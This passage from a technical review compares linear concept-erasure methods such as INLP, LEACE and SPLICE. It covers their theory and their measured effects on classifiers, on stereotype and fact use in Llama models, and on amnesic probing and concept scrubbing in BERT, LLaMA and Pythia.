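LEACE is better than SPLICE for at least one kind of frozen predictor, even though SPLICE preserves the task covariance. The least-squares prediction of the profession label from the original hidden states is x₁/4, with a mean squared error of 0.75. The table compares keeping this predictor fixed with refitting it.

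| | Orthogonal projection | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited version of (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.8, −0.2) | (1, 0) |
| Mean squared change | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Share of squared task covariance kept | 50% | 68% | 100% |
| Squared error, frozen predictor | 0.828 | 0.800 | 0.813 |
| Squared error, refitted predictor | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

With LEACE, the frozen predictor does as well as a refitted one. The same is true of any least-squares predictor, because LEACE minimises the mean squared change under every weighting of the coordinates. The error that an edit adds to such a predictor is a weighted squared change, so no other linear edit that guards the concept can add less. SPLICE preserves the covariance between x₁ and the profession, but it also puts all of x₂ into the first feature as noise.

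SPLICE can still do better under other conditions. A classifier with a fixed threshold may need the task signal to keep its original strength, and a different range may work better on data with a different mix of genders and professions. Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when the range will help, and they report that SPLICE sometimes fails when they apply it in a model's middle layers.

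*LEACE* reports a larger loss in LLaMA 7B for spectral attribute removal (SAL) than for its own method. Both methods choose their kernels by the same rule, but SAL used an orthogonal projection, which gave it a different range, and did not correct for the mean of the hidden states. The result therefore does not show how much of the gap came from the difference in range.

### Concepts correlated with the task

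Erasing gender raised the lowest achievable error for profession from 0.75 to 0.80. The hidden states explained 25% of the variance in the profession label before the edit and 20% afterwards, a loss of one fifth.

For least-squares predictions and a concept with two values, the share lost is the squared correlation between the best linear predictions of the concept and of the task from the original hidden states. In the example, these predictions are 0.125x₁ + 0.5x₂ for gender and 0.25x₁ for profession, and their squared correlation is 0.2. The share is zero exactly when the hidden states' covariances with the concept and with the task are at right angles after whitening, the same condition that makes SPLICE and LEACE coincide.

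The formula concerns the predictions, not the labels. Even if gender and profession were uncorrelated in the dataset, erasing gender would still reduce the explained variance by a fifth here, because both labels covary with the first feature. Oracle LEACE, which is given each person's gender, would avoid this loss. Subtracting the mean of each gender would remove some noise from the first feature and raise the share of variance explained to about 27%.

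When profession and gender are correlated, removing gender from biographies can limit how accurately a classifier predicts profession, even if the removal method knows each person's gender. Suppose that 90 of 100 men are professors, but only 10 of 100 women. A classifier with no information about gender must, on average, label the same share of men and women as professors. If it labels 50 people in each group as professors, it misses at least 40 male professors and mislabels at least 40 women. Its accuracy is therefore at most 60%, and choosing a different share does not raise that limit. A classifier with access to gender could reach 90% from gender alone, by labeling every man a professor and no woman.

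Linear erasure equalises only the average scores of men and women. Applying a threshold to those scores might still select more men than women, so the 60% limit applies only to complete erasure. Even so, if the original hidden states predicted both labels perfectly, the correlation between the predictions would be 0.8, and linearly erasing gender would remove 64% of the explained variance in profession.

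The loss of accuracy depends on the population as well as on the edit. If gender and profession are unrelated in a population, a classifier could in principle predict profession perfectly without access to gender. Holstege and colleagues train on biographies in which the two are strongly correlated and test on biographies in which they are uncorrelated. A method scores higher on this test if it keeps information about profession beyond what gender reveals. The test does not measure how much accuracy the same method would lose where the correlation persists.

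Information theory gives a general limit for complete erasure. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that the edited states can carry no more information about the original states than

H(X | A),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, X is the original hidden state and A is the concept. The expression is the uncertainty about the hidden state that remains once someone knows the concept. The proof assumes a finite set of possible hidden states, each belonging to a single class. For two equally common classes, the loss is then at least one bit. If the task needs that bit, no cleverer edit can return it without bringing the concept back.

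Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, state the assumption behind harmless erasure explicitly. They treat a hidden state as a combination of the concept and everything else, and their guarantees require the two to be statistically independent. If the other content reveals something about the concept, no edit can both erase the concept completely and keep all of that content. In their simulations, small departures from independence caused only small losses. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves that image-generation models have a similar conflict between removing one concept and leaving related concepts intact.

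### Steering and the role of the mean

Adding a fixed steering vector to every hidden state moves the men's mean and the women's mean by the same amount, so a newly trained linear probe would detect gender exactly as well as before. A different form of steering does erase the concept. It takes the difference between the class means as its steering direction, s, and subtracts each hidden state's component along it:

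h − (s·h)s

Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the LEACE formula simplifies to this one when the hidden states are standardised, meaning they have zero mean and are already whitened.

Standardisation is sufficient for the result but not necessary. *LEACE* gives the exact condition for its matrix to be an orthogonal projection. For a concept with two values, the component along s must be uncorrelated with every component at right angles to it. The two-feature example does not meet this condition, because x₁ varies more than x₂. In that case, the steering formula gives the orthogonal projection instead of the smaller edit that LEACE makes.

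The formula also requires s to have length 1. In the example, the difference between the means is (1, 1), which has a squared length of 2. Without rescaling, the formula would subtract twice the intended amount and move the men's mean to where the women's had been. Gaintseva and colleagues use this doubling deliberately to swap one concept for its opposite.

A nonzero mean causes a different problem. If we move the whole dataset so that its average is (4, 2), the men's mean becomes (4.5, 2.5) and the women's becomes (3.5, 1.5). Subtracting the component along (1, 1) sends both class means to (1, −1). This erases gender linearly, but it also shifts every hidden state by an additional (−3, −3). That shift raises the mean squared change by 18, from 2.5 to 20.5, without erasing anything further.

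*LEACE* proves that the two costs simply add up. For an edit Px + b, the mean squared change equals the change that P makes to the centred data plus the squared length of

PE[X] + b − E[X].

The best constant makes this vector zero, so b = E[X] − PE[X]. This is equivalent to subtracting the component of x − E[X] along the deleted direction instead of the component of x. Omitting the constant shifts the hidden states by an amount that depends on how far their average lies along that direction, which may have little to do with how strongly they express the concept. A refitted linear classifier can compensate by adjusting its own constant, but a frozen network receives the shifted states as they are.

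### What squared distance leaves out

All of these results measure the size of an edit by its squared distance from the original vector, but a language model's loss depends on what its later layers do with the edited vector. If the next layer multiplies its input by ten, the squared error in its output is a hundred times the squared distance of the edit. Bounding the loss would require a limit on how much the rest of the network can amplify a change, and that limit can be very large when many layers each amplify it.

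*LEACE* justifies squared distance as a local approximation to other measures of how far two distributions differ. For a sufficiently small edit, the change in a smooth loss is roughly a term proportional to the edit plus a quadratic term, which is a weighted squared distance. If one fixed set of weights described the quadratic term for all hidden states, LEACE would minimize its average. But in a real network, the weights vary from one hidden state to another, and the proportional term need not average out to zero. The edits are also not always small; in the two-feature example, even LEACE changes the hidden states by 32% of their total variance.

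A nonlinear unit can also depend on combinations of features that never occur in the edited states. For example, a unit might respond only when x₁ and x₂ are both above 1. After LEACE, the second feature is always minus a quarter of the first, so they are never both positive and the unit never responds. It also never responds after the orthogonal projection, which gives the features opposite signs, or after SPLICE, which sets the second feature to zero. Retraining would not restore the unit's function, because the difference x₁ − x₂ doesn't determine whether both features are high.

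Simai and colleagues face the same difficulty with a nonlinear method that learns to rebuild each hidden state from an edited version and the concept label. They note that a small squared error in the rebuilt state does not guarantee that the other content has survived, because hidden states that differ in an important way may be close together. They need an additional assumption to get that guarantee from a small error.

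## Experiments on frozen embeddings

The simplest way to measure how much a projection hurts performance is to leave the rest of the network out of the experiment. Researchers run each text through a language model once and store a single vector for it, called an embedding. With BERT, this is usually the last-layer hidden state of a special token at the start of the text. They fit a projection on some of the embeddings, apply it to all of them, and check how well a classifier still does its task. Only the classifier comes after the projection, so no later layer can amplify the edit or rebuild the concept.

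Researchers can refit the classifier to the edited embeddings to measure how much useful information is left, or keep its original weights, which is closer to the situation of a layer inside a language model.

### Biographies and the true positive rate gap

Much of this work uses Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues gathered from the web and released in 2019. Each biography is labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions. The task is to predict the profession, and the concept to erase is gender. Ravfogel and colleagues used 393,423 of these biographies to evaluate INLP, with 65% for training and 25% for testing. A classifier that always guesses the most common profession is right about 30% of the time.

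Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a classifier treats men and women alike, so these experiments also report a true positive rate gap. The true positive rate for nurses is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses. If it recognises 90% of the female nurses and 60% of the male ones, the gap for that profession is 0.3. A single figure for all professions comes from squaring the gaps, averaging them and taking the square root:

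gap = √( average over professions of (rate for women − rate for men)² )

Gaps of 0.3 and −0.1 give a combined gap of 0.22. Squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling out, but also hides which gender the classifier favours.

*LEACE* reports that erasing gender from BERT's embeddings lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between its recognition rates for men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. Before the edit, the classifier was much better at recognising women in professions where women were common. The edit weakened this pattern, lowering the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the classifier to the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction.

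*LEACE* doesn't explain the rebound. The likely reason is that an edit can guard gender across a whole dataset and still leave it readable within a single profession, a problem Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed when designing INLP. Suppose a dataset contains 75 female nurses, 25 female surgeons, 25 male nurses and 75 male surgeons, and one feature survives the erasure, with a value of 1 for female nurses, −3 for female surgeons and 0 for every man. The feature averages zero for both genders, so gender is linearly guarded. A classifier refitted to this feature will label people as nurses when the value is above zero. It will be right about everyone except the male nurses, for an accuracy of 87.5%.

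The original classifier may have given such a feature little weight because easier evidence was available. Refitting optimizes only for accuracy, so the new classifier will use whatever evidence is left, including features that identify a profession better in one gender than in the other.

### What INLP and R-LACE cost on the same data

The earlier methods produced quite different figures on these biographies. In every row except the first, the researchers refitted the classifier after the edit.

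| Edit to BERT embeddings | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE, classifier not refitted | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |
| INLP, 300 probes (2020) | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| INLP, 100 directions (2022) | 79.1% → 71.9% | 0.145 → 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction (2022) | 79.1% → 78.9% | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions (2022) | 79.1% → 77.3% | 0.145 → 0.102 |

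The starting points differ because the set-ups differ; for the 2022 experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues first compressed the embeddings to 300 dimensions. Comparisons are therefore safest within a single experiment, as in the 2022 rows. There, INLP and R-LACE both lowered a gender probe's accuracy to about that of a constant guess, but INLP reduced profession accuracy by 7.2 points, while R-LACE with one direction reduced it by 0.3. INLP deleted 100 directions, but that accounts for less than half of the difference, since R-LACE reduced profession accuracy by only 1.9 points when it also deleted 100. The rest arose because INLP chose directions that mattered more for the task.

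INLP's larger deletion also improved fairness only slightly more than R-LACE did, lowering the gap to 0.099, compared with 0.109 for a single R-LACE direction. The one-direction R-LACE edit reduced the gap by 25% after refitting, close to the 20% for LEACE.

When BERT is fine-tuned on the professions before the erasure, accuracy starts at 85.1%, and removing even 100 INLP directions lowers it by only 0.1 points. Fine-tuning probably makes the professions so distinct that the classifier can lose some information without losing accuracy. But the gap falls only from 0.123 to 0.113, a smaller reduction than without fine-tuning. Ravfogel and colleagues compared this with the usual alternative at the time, which trains the whole network against an adversary that tries to predict gender. A fresh probe could still predict gender from those embeddings with over 99% accuracy, and the gap was no smaller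 than with ordinary fine-tuning.

INLP's effect on accuracy also depends on the kind of embedding. When Ravfogel and colleagues represented each biography by its word counts, INLP raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% and lowered the gap from 0.203 to 0.124. When they used a sum of FastText word vectors, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 73.0%. With word counts, they could also see how the projection changed the classifier's weight for each word. The words whose weights changed most included "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", but also some with no obvious connection to gender, which Ravfogel and colleagues suspect reflect chance correlations in the data.

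### When the concept predicts the task

Gender and profession are only moderately related across the 28 professions. To see what happens as the relationship strengthens, Ravfogel and colleagues used tweets by speakers of African American English and of Standard American English. The task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the concept to erase was the writer's group. When the groups were equally common among happy and sad tweets, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When one group wrote 70% of the happy tweets and 30% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 81% to 66%. When those shares were 80% and 20%, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, and the gap between the groups fell from 0.45 to 0.15.

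Part of this loss arises because the classifier can no longer use the removed concept. If the test tweets had the same mix, a classifier that labelled equal shares of both groups as happy could be right at most 70% of the time in the last condition, so 67% is close to the maximum. In the 70% condition the maximum would be 80%, and INLP scored 14 points lower. Few real classifiers would reach that maximum, but the gap is large enough to suggest that INLP also damaged information about sentiment.

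Holstege and colleagues avoided the first kind of loss in their test of SPLICE by using test biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. They reduced the task to predicting whether a person was a professor, and built training sets in which the share of people who were either male professors or women in other jobs ranged from 50% to 90%. After fine-tuning BERT and projecting its last-layer embeddings, they refitted the classifier with a penalty on large weights. They measured overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy for the combination of gender and profession where it is lowest.

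SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL on both measures as the match between gender and profession grew stronger, because it preserves more of the task covariance. At a 90% match, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared task covariance and SAL 0.1%, while SPLICE keeps all of it by construction. The methods ranked in the same order on a second dataset, which contained toxic and harmless comments in English, German and French, with language as the concept to erase.

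By the refitting theorem, SPLICE's lead must come from the penalty. The penalty hurts a classifier most when the projection has greatly shrunk the task signal, as SAL did here.

With all 28 professions and their natural mix of men and women, SPLICE had almost no advantage over LEACE. Without refitting, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 81.1% with SPLICE or LEACE and to 78.4% with SAL. Refitting brought all three to about 81.5%, level with the unedited embeddings. The gap again rose after refitting, though by less than in *LEACE*. After LEACE, the gap was 0.121 with the old classifier and 0.131 with the refitted one, while on unedited embeddings refitting left it at 0.142. With SAL, the gap fell slightly on refitting, from 0.133 to 0.129.

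### Stereotypes and facts in Llama models

Holstege and colleagues also edited the last layer of three of Meta's Llama models, without retraining them, to erase gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual information about gender. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each of 320 professions had a stereotype score, high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress".

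To measure how much a model relied on each, they fitted a regression:

log(probability of "he" / probability of "she") = a × stereotype score + b × factual score + constant

The table gives the exponentials of a and b, the factors by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a score rises by one unit. A factor of 1 means the score makes no difference. The researchers fitted the projections on 219 professions and tested on the others, choosing test prompts for which the two scores were uncorrelated.

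| Model | Factor | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Fact | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Fact | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Fact | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed the stereotype but slightly overcorrected, leaving factors below 1, which mean a weak preference in the opposite direction. SAL did the most damage to factual gender information. LEACE did much less in the two Llama 2 models, and the exponentials exaggerate that damage, since a fall from 15.71 to 12.14 is a fall in b from 2.75 to 2.50.

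Holstege and colleagues describe SPLICE as increasing or preserving the use of factual information, which is true for the Llama 2 models but not for Llama 3.1 8B, where the factual factor fell by 29%. An increase, such as the rise from 15.71 to 24.27 in one model, is also a change in behaviour rather than preservation. Applying SPLICE to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B raised the factor to 78.17, five times its original value. With a frozen output layer, a model's preference can become much stronger even when the task covariance is unchanged.

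A similar effect appeared in photographs of faces when SPLICE was used to erase smiling from the raw pixels while preserving glasses. SPLICE darkened the area around the eyes of people who wore glasses and tended to lighten it for people who did not, exaggerating the feature it was supposed to preserve.

The second language test used Winobias, a set of sentences with two professions and a pronoun. In one, a mechanic gives a clerk a present because "he" won the lottery. The model has to name the profession the pronoun refers to. The right answer fits the stereotype in half the sentences and goes against it in the other half. Holstege and colleagues erased that distinction while preserving the covariance with the 40 possible answers. SPLICE improved accuracy more than LEACE and SAL did in two of the three models, especially on sentences that go against the stereotype. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE's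 performance got worse as they edited more layers, possibly because it had to preserve so many directions at once for the 40 answers.

### When erasure improves the embeddings

In all these tests, the best result was usually that erasure did no harm. *The Medium Is Not the Message* describes tasks in which erasure improved performance. If a political scientist embeds senators' tweets along with summaries of congressional bills and then groups the texts by similarity, many of the groups may contain mostly tweets or mostly bills. The paper uses LEACE to erase each text's source or language from the embeddings of ten models.

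For one test they mixed newspaper articles with bill summaries and sorted them into 21 clusters, the number of policy topics in the data. They scored the clusters by purity, the extent to which each contains texts on a single topic. With MiniLM, a small embedding model, purity rose from 0.346 to 0.507. All ten models improved on every combination of sources, though sometimes by very little. E5-small, for example, went from 0.289 to 0.290 on executive orders and newspapers.

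The edit changed the search results more. Given a German or Italian summary of a Swiss court case, E5-large ranked the matching summary in the other language first 17.5% of the time before the edit and 82.6% afterwards. In a search that matched summaries of US Supreme Court cases between Wikipedia and a legal website, E5-small's success rate rose from 39.8% to 75.2%.

Deleting information from embeddings can improve search. Suppose the first number in an embedding encodes language and the second encodes the case. A German summary of case A is (3, 1), a French summary of the same case is (−3, 1), and a German summary of case B is (3, −1). Search engines often compare embeddings by their dot product. The German summary of case A has a dot product of −9 + 1 = −8 with the French summary of case A and 9 − 1 = 8 with the German summary of case B, so a search for texts similar to it returns the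 wrong case. With the first number deleted, the dot products are 1 and −1, and the search returns the right case.

A trained classifier could have learned to ignore the first number, but a dot product weights every direction equally. This is probably why erasure helps so much more here than in the biographies. Erasure should help most when the unwanted concept accounts for much of the variation among the embeddings. Consistent with this, the improvement across the search tasks had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. For the German and French court summaries, that direction separated the two languages almost perfectly.

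Erasure did not help when the researchers tried to remove the source from English news articles, which came from dozens of outlets with only a handful of articles each. They also mention that other researchers had earlier gotten mixed results when erasing language for searches with short queries. Their derivation assumes that a text's content is uncorrelated with its source, so if tweets and bills tend to deal with different topics, erasing the source will also remove some information about the topic.

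To check for hidden damage, the researchers applied erasers fitted on one collection to standard benchmarks made from other texts. No retrieval score fell by as much as 0.01. An eraser for two sources deletes only one direction out of several hundred, so this result is little evidence about concepts with many values. The choice of direction clearly mattered, though, because deleting the first principal component, also a single direction, drastically lowered scores on the same legal benchmarks.

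Word vectors allow a similar test because researchers also compare them by similarity. Ravfogel and colleagues used SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, and found that erasing gender with INLP raised the correlation between GloVe vectors and human ratings from 0.373 to 0.489. In the later experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, removing one direction with R-LACE barely changed the correlation, which went from 0.399 to 0.392. INLP's gain therefore probably came from the other directions it removed, not from the loss of gender.

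### The objection to probes

Kumar and colleagues object to probe-based removal because a probe's direction can mix the concept with features of the task, a risk INLP runs in every round. Consistent with this objection, INLP lost 7.2 points on the biographies, while R-LACE lost 0.3 and hid gender about equally well.

The objection does not apply to later methods when the feature that helps the probe is unrelated to the concept. In an example from the appendix to *LEACE*, the second feature is the first plus the label, so a probe isolates the label by subtracting the first feature from the second. Its direction is (−1, 1), and removing that direction leaves only a mixture of the two features. The label can still be read from the mixture, so INLP needs a second round, which removes everything that is left. LEACE, SAL and mean projection leave the first feature untouched because it has no covariance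 with the label.

They do not escape the problem when the task feature is itself correlated with the concept. Suppose that one coordinate is gender, with +1 for men and −1 for women, and the other is profession, with +1 for professors and −1 for everyone else, and that the two agree for 90% of people. Their covariances with gender are then 1 and 0.8. Any projection that guards gender must delete the direction (1, 0.8), which leaves only

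profession − 0.8 × gender.

All professors had a profession score of 1 before, but male professors now score 0.2 and female professors 1.8. In real, noisy data, many male professors would fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

Deleting only the gender coordinate would keep the profession intact, but a probe could then predict gender from profession with 90% accuracy. The damage here comes from requiring linear guardedness, so replacing the probe with a better way of choosing directions cannot prevent it. SPLICE can only restore the strength of the signal that remains. Holstege and colleagues mention several other methods that try to preserve task information by deleting different directions, but all of them give up guardedness.

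The classifiers in these experiments made one decision per text, and the Llama tests scored only the model's prediction at the end of a prompt. None of the experiments tested generated text. When a model generates text, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so an edit that slightly distorts every prediction could do damage that would not show up in these tests.

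## Removing information inside a running model

When a projection edits a hidden state partway through a language model, later layers can amplify the damage or rebuild the concept. Researchers have used such edits mostly for amnesic probing, in which they erase a concept at one layer, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure how much the model's predictions change.

### The original study on BERT

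For most of their results, Elazar and colleagues edited BERT's last layer, so only the step that turns hidden states into word probabilities came after the projection. They ran each experiment in two versions. In the unmasked version, BERT could see the word it had to predict and was right 94.1% of the time. In the masked version, a blank replaced the word, so BERT had to infer it from context and was right 57.0% of the time.

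The masked version is closer to what BERT learned in training. In this version, erasing coarse part of speech with INLP lowered accuracy to 33.3%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 54.6%. Erasing fine-grained part of speech, which has 45 classes instead of 12, lowered accuracy to 6.0%, compared with 24.7% for random deletion. Erasing the starts of phrases lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

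Accuracy fell most on function words, dropping from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the". On nouns it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. After the edit, BERT often predicted a content word where a function word belonged, for example "rotate" instead of "and". Across 12,700 positions that held a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, it predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it.

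We would expect this pattern from a model that is missing part-of-speech information, because knowing that the next word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. General damage would be less likely to follow word classes so closely, and deleting random directions slightly raised accuracy on determiners.

### Which layer matters most

*LEACE* repeats the experiment on unmasked BERT, erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, but a probe could still predict the tags better than a constant guess. The LEACE method deleted 17 dimensions. INLP changed BERT's predictions most when applied to layer 6, whereas LEACE had a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. *LEACE* concludes that BERT's use of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, and that INLP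 deletes too much for anyone to attribute its effect to the concept.

The choice of control may explain part of the shift from layer 6 to layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had already found the largest effect at layer 11 of unmasked BERT, using INLP. At each layer, they compared INLP with deleting the same number of random directions, which partly corrects for the general damage that deletion causes. The random control in *LEACE* deletes only 18 dimensions, which is a fair comparison for LEACE but far too few for INLP.

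Later layers can restore information erased from an early layer, so a small effect from editing an early layer doesn't show that the layer makes no use of part of speech. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers of unmasked BERT, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points when they edited one of the remaining layers. The word itself is in the input, so later layers can presumably work out its part of speech again.

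In the masked version, the later layers don't have the word itself. After part of speech was erased at layer 2, probes on every later layer were 33% to 42% accurate, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most common tag. The edits that hurt word prediction most were at layer 12 and around layer 3. Early layers can therefore matter a great deal when later layers don't replace the missing information.

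### INLP, mean projection and LEACE compared

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the full procedure with all three methods in 2025. The table shows BERT's accuracy in the masked version. The figures in brackets are its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions.

| Edit | Coarse part of speech | Fine-grained part of speech | Dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
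| INLP | 33.3% (54.3%) | 13.9% (4.7%) | 17.0% (9.2%) |
| Mean projection | 48.6% (56.9%) | 34.2% (56.7%) | 44.6% (56.7%) |
| LEACE | 50.4% (56.7%) | 37.6% (56.6%) | 48.2% (56.5%) |

Erasing coarse part of speech with LEACE lowered performance by 6.6 points, compared with 23.7 for INLP. Most of the loss in the original study therefore seems to have come from damage to information other than part of speech.

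Mean projection and LEACE should delete the same directions, yet LEACE did less harm in every column. The difference was larger in the unmasked version, where erasing dependency labels led to a loss of 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE. Since both methods remove the same information, mean projection's extra loss must come from the form in which the remaining information reaches BERT's frozen output step.

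### What the controls can establish

In two columns of the table, random deletion did more harm than INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues interpret such results as a failure of INLP, but the random control was also flawed. To erase the fine-grained tags, INLP used 900 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of BERT's hidden states. Because INLP's directions overlap, removing them deleted only 440 dimensions. Random directions rarely overlap in this way, so removing 900 of them deletes all 768. The 4.7% in the table is probably BERT's score when every hidden state is the same vector.

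The number of directions deleted also explains most of a failed replication. In the unmasked version, INLP lowered accuracy to 12.3% in the original experiment by Elazar and colleagues and to 14.6% in the replication by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues. With random deletion, accuracy was 56.5% in the original and 4.9% in the replication. The original control deleted 585 directions and left 183 dimensions, while the replication's control deleted 765 and left about three.

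For methods that delete few directions, the random control is instead too mild. Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the masked version, the average similarity between the original and edited states was 0.97 after deleting 41 random directions. Erasing dependency labels deleted the same number of directions but changed the states much more, with a similarity of 0.81 for mean projection and 0.89 for LEACE. A stricter control would delete directions that are unrelated to the concept but along which the hidden states vary as much as they do along the directions the targeted edit removes.

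The other control gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains its final step. For dependency labels in the unmasked version, this brought accuracy to 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE, but only to 87.1% after INLP. Accuracy was originally 94.1%, but Elazar and colleagues found that the labels and retraining add three to four points even without an erasure. Full recovery would therefore be about 97% or 98%, which mean projection and LEACE come close to.

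That result is weaker evidence of a precise edit than it looks. To add the labels, the researchers had to remove part of BERT's output network, which lowered accuracy after LEACE to 0.1% before any retraining. Much of the recovery must have come from the retraining, which can also adapt the output step to distorted hidden states. Retraining without the labels would show how much the labels contributed.

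### Testing the inference where the answer is known

Kumar and colleagues tested amnesic probing on classifiers they knew did not use the concept. A valid method should have left their predictions unchanged. After INLP, the classifiers either became less accurate, as in the earlier example of gender and profession, or began to use the concept.

They also prove that a probe trained to leave the widest gap between two classes uses features of the task whenever those features widen the gap for the examples closest to the boundary, even when the concept's own features already separate the classes without error. Once INLP's first projection has mixed task and concept, no later projection can separate them. In experiments on language inference, sentiment and tweets, INLP removed more task information as the concept and the task became more correlated, until the classifier was guessing at random.

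Canby and colleagues respond that these failures are specific to removal methods and do not discredit every edit to hidden states. In their tests on BERT, the methods that replace a concept's value were more reliable at every layer than INLP and R-LACE, which remove the concept. They measured reliability as the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. The more reliable edits also changed BERT's predictions more.

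The completeness score in that comparison can understate how well the removal methods work, because it is highest when a probe assigns equal probability to every value of the concept. If 70% of subjects were singular and the probe gave "singular" a 70% probability every time after the edit, the score would be 0.6, even though the probe was no longer getting any information about the concept from the hidden state. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that the label frequencies are a better target when the aim is to remove a concept rather than to study a model. They did not test LEACE.

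*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting models, contrasts amnesic probing with activation patching, which copies part of a hidden state from one text into the model's run on another. Amnesic probing erases a concept to test whether a prediction depends on it, while patching tests whether the concept is enough to produce the prediction.

### Concept scrubbing

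Since later layers can rebuild what an edit removes from one layer, *LEACE* introduces a procedure called concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. INLP is unsuitable for this because its damage accumulates until the model's output turns to gibberish. Scrubbing starts at the first layer and repeats four steps:

1. Collect the hidden states that enter the layer.
2. Fit a LEACE projection to them, using the concept labels.
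3. Edit the hidden states with that projection.
4. Run the layer on the edited states to produce the input to the next layer.

The order matters because editing one layer changes the hidden states in every later layer. Suppose layer 2 of the unedited model receives part-of-speech information along the direction (1, 1), and a projection fitted to those states deletes that direction. After an edit to layer 1, any part-of-speech information that layer 1 reconstructs may reach layer 2 along (1, 0) instead. An orthogonal projection that deletes (1, 1) turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), so a probe can still find the concept. Fitting each projection to states that have already passed through the earlier edits avoids this problem.

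The procedure can store the hidden states of every text, which took up to 500 gigabytes in these experiments. It can instead recompute them from the start for each layer, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Part of speech in seven models

*LEACE* applies scrubbing to three of Meta's LLaMA models and four of EleutherAI's Pythia models. The researchers used an automatic part-of-speech tagger to label text from each family's training distribution. They fitted the projections on about four million tokens and measured the loss on another four million. Each projection edits the input to a transformer block just after normalisation, which rescales the hidden state.

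The table gives the loss in bits per byte. The random control deletes as many directions as LEACE does, and the last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
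| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Even the smallest increase in loss from LEACE is severe. In LLaMA 7B, the loss grew by a factor of 2.5, enough to raise a perplexity of 8 to about 180. Using context lowers the unedited model's loss by 2.21 bits per byte compared with predicting from token frequencies alone, and scrubbing removed 47% of that improvement.

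*LEACE* takes these results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part of speech. The random control supports this conclusion only weakly, because in the larger models it deletes fewer than 20 of several thousand directions and so barely changes the hidden states. It had a visible effect only in Pythia 160M, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions.

The comparison with SAL is more useful because both methods erase the same concept. SAL's loss was higher in all seven models, by 0.60 to 1.51 bits per byte, and *LEACE* attributes the difference to collateral damage. An experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech.

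The Pythia results show that LEACE does damage beyond removing information. After scrubbing, Pythia 6.9B had a loss of 3.57 bits per byte, compared with 2.66 for a predictor that ignores context. A model that had only lost information could match that predictor by giving each token a probability equal to its frequency. At least 0.91 bits per byte of Pythia 6.9B's loss must therefore come from frozen layers responding badly to the edited vectors and giving high probabilities to the wrong tokens. The same reasoning applies to Pythia 160M and 12B under LEACE, and to every model under SAL.

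The LLaMA models' loss stayed below the token-frequency loss under LEACE, so we can't use this argument to tell whether it rose because the models need part-of-speech information or because the edits damaged them in other ways. Scrubbing raised the loss more in larger models, by 1.04 bits per byte in the 7B model and 1.34 in the 30B model. Larger models might depend more on part of speech, but they also have more layers, and so more edits whose side effects can accumulate.

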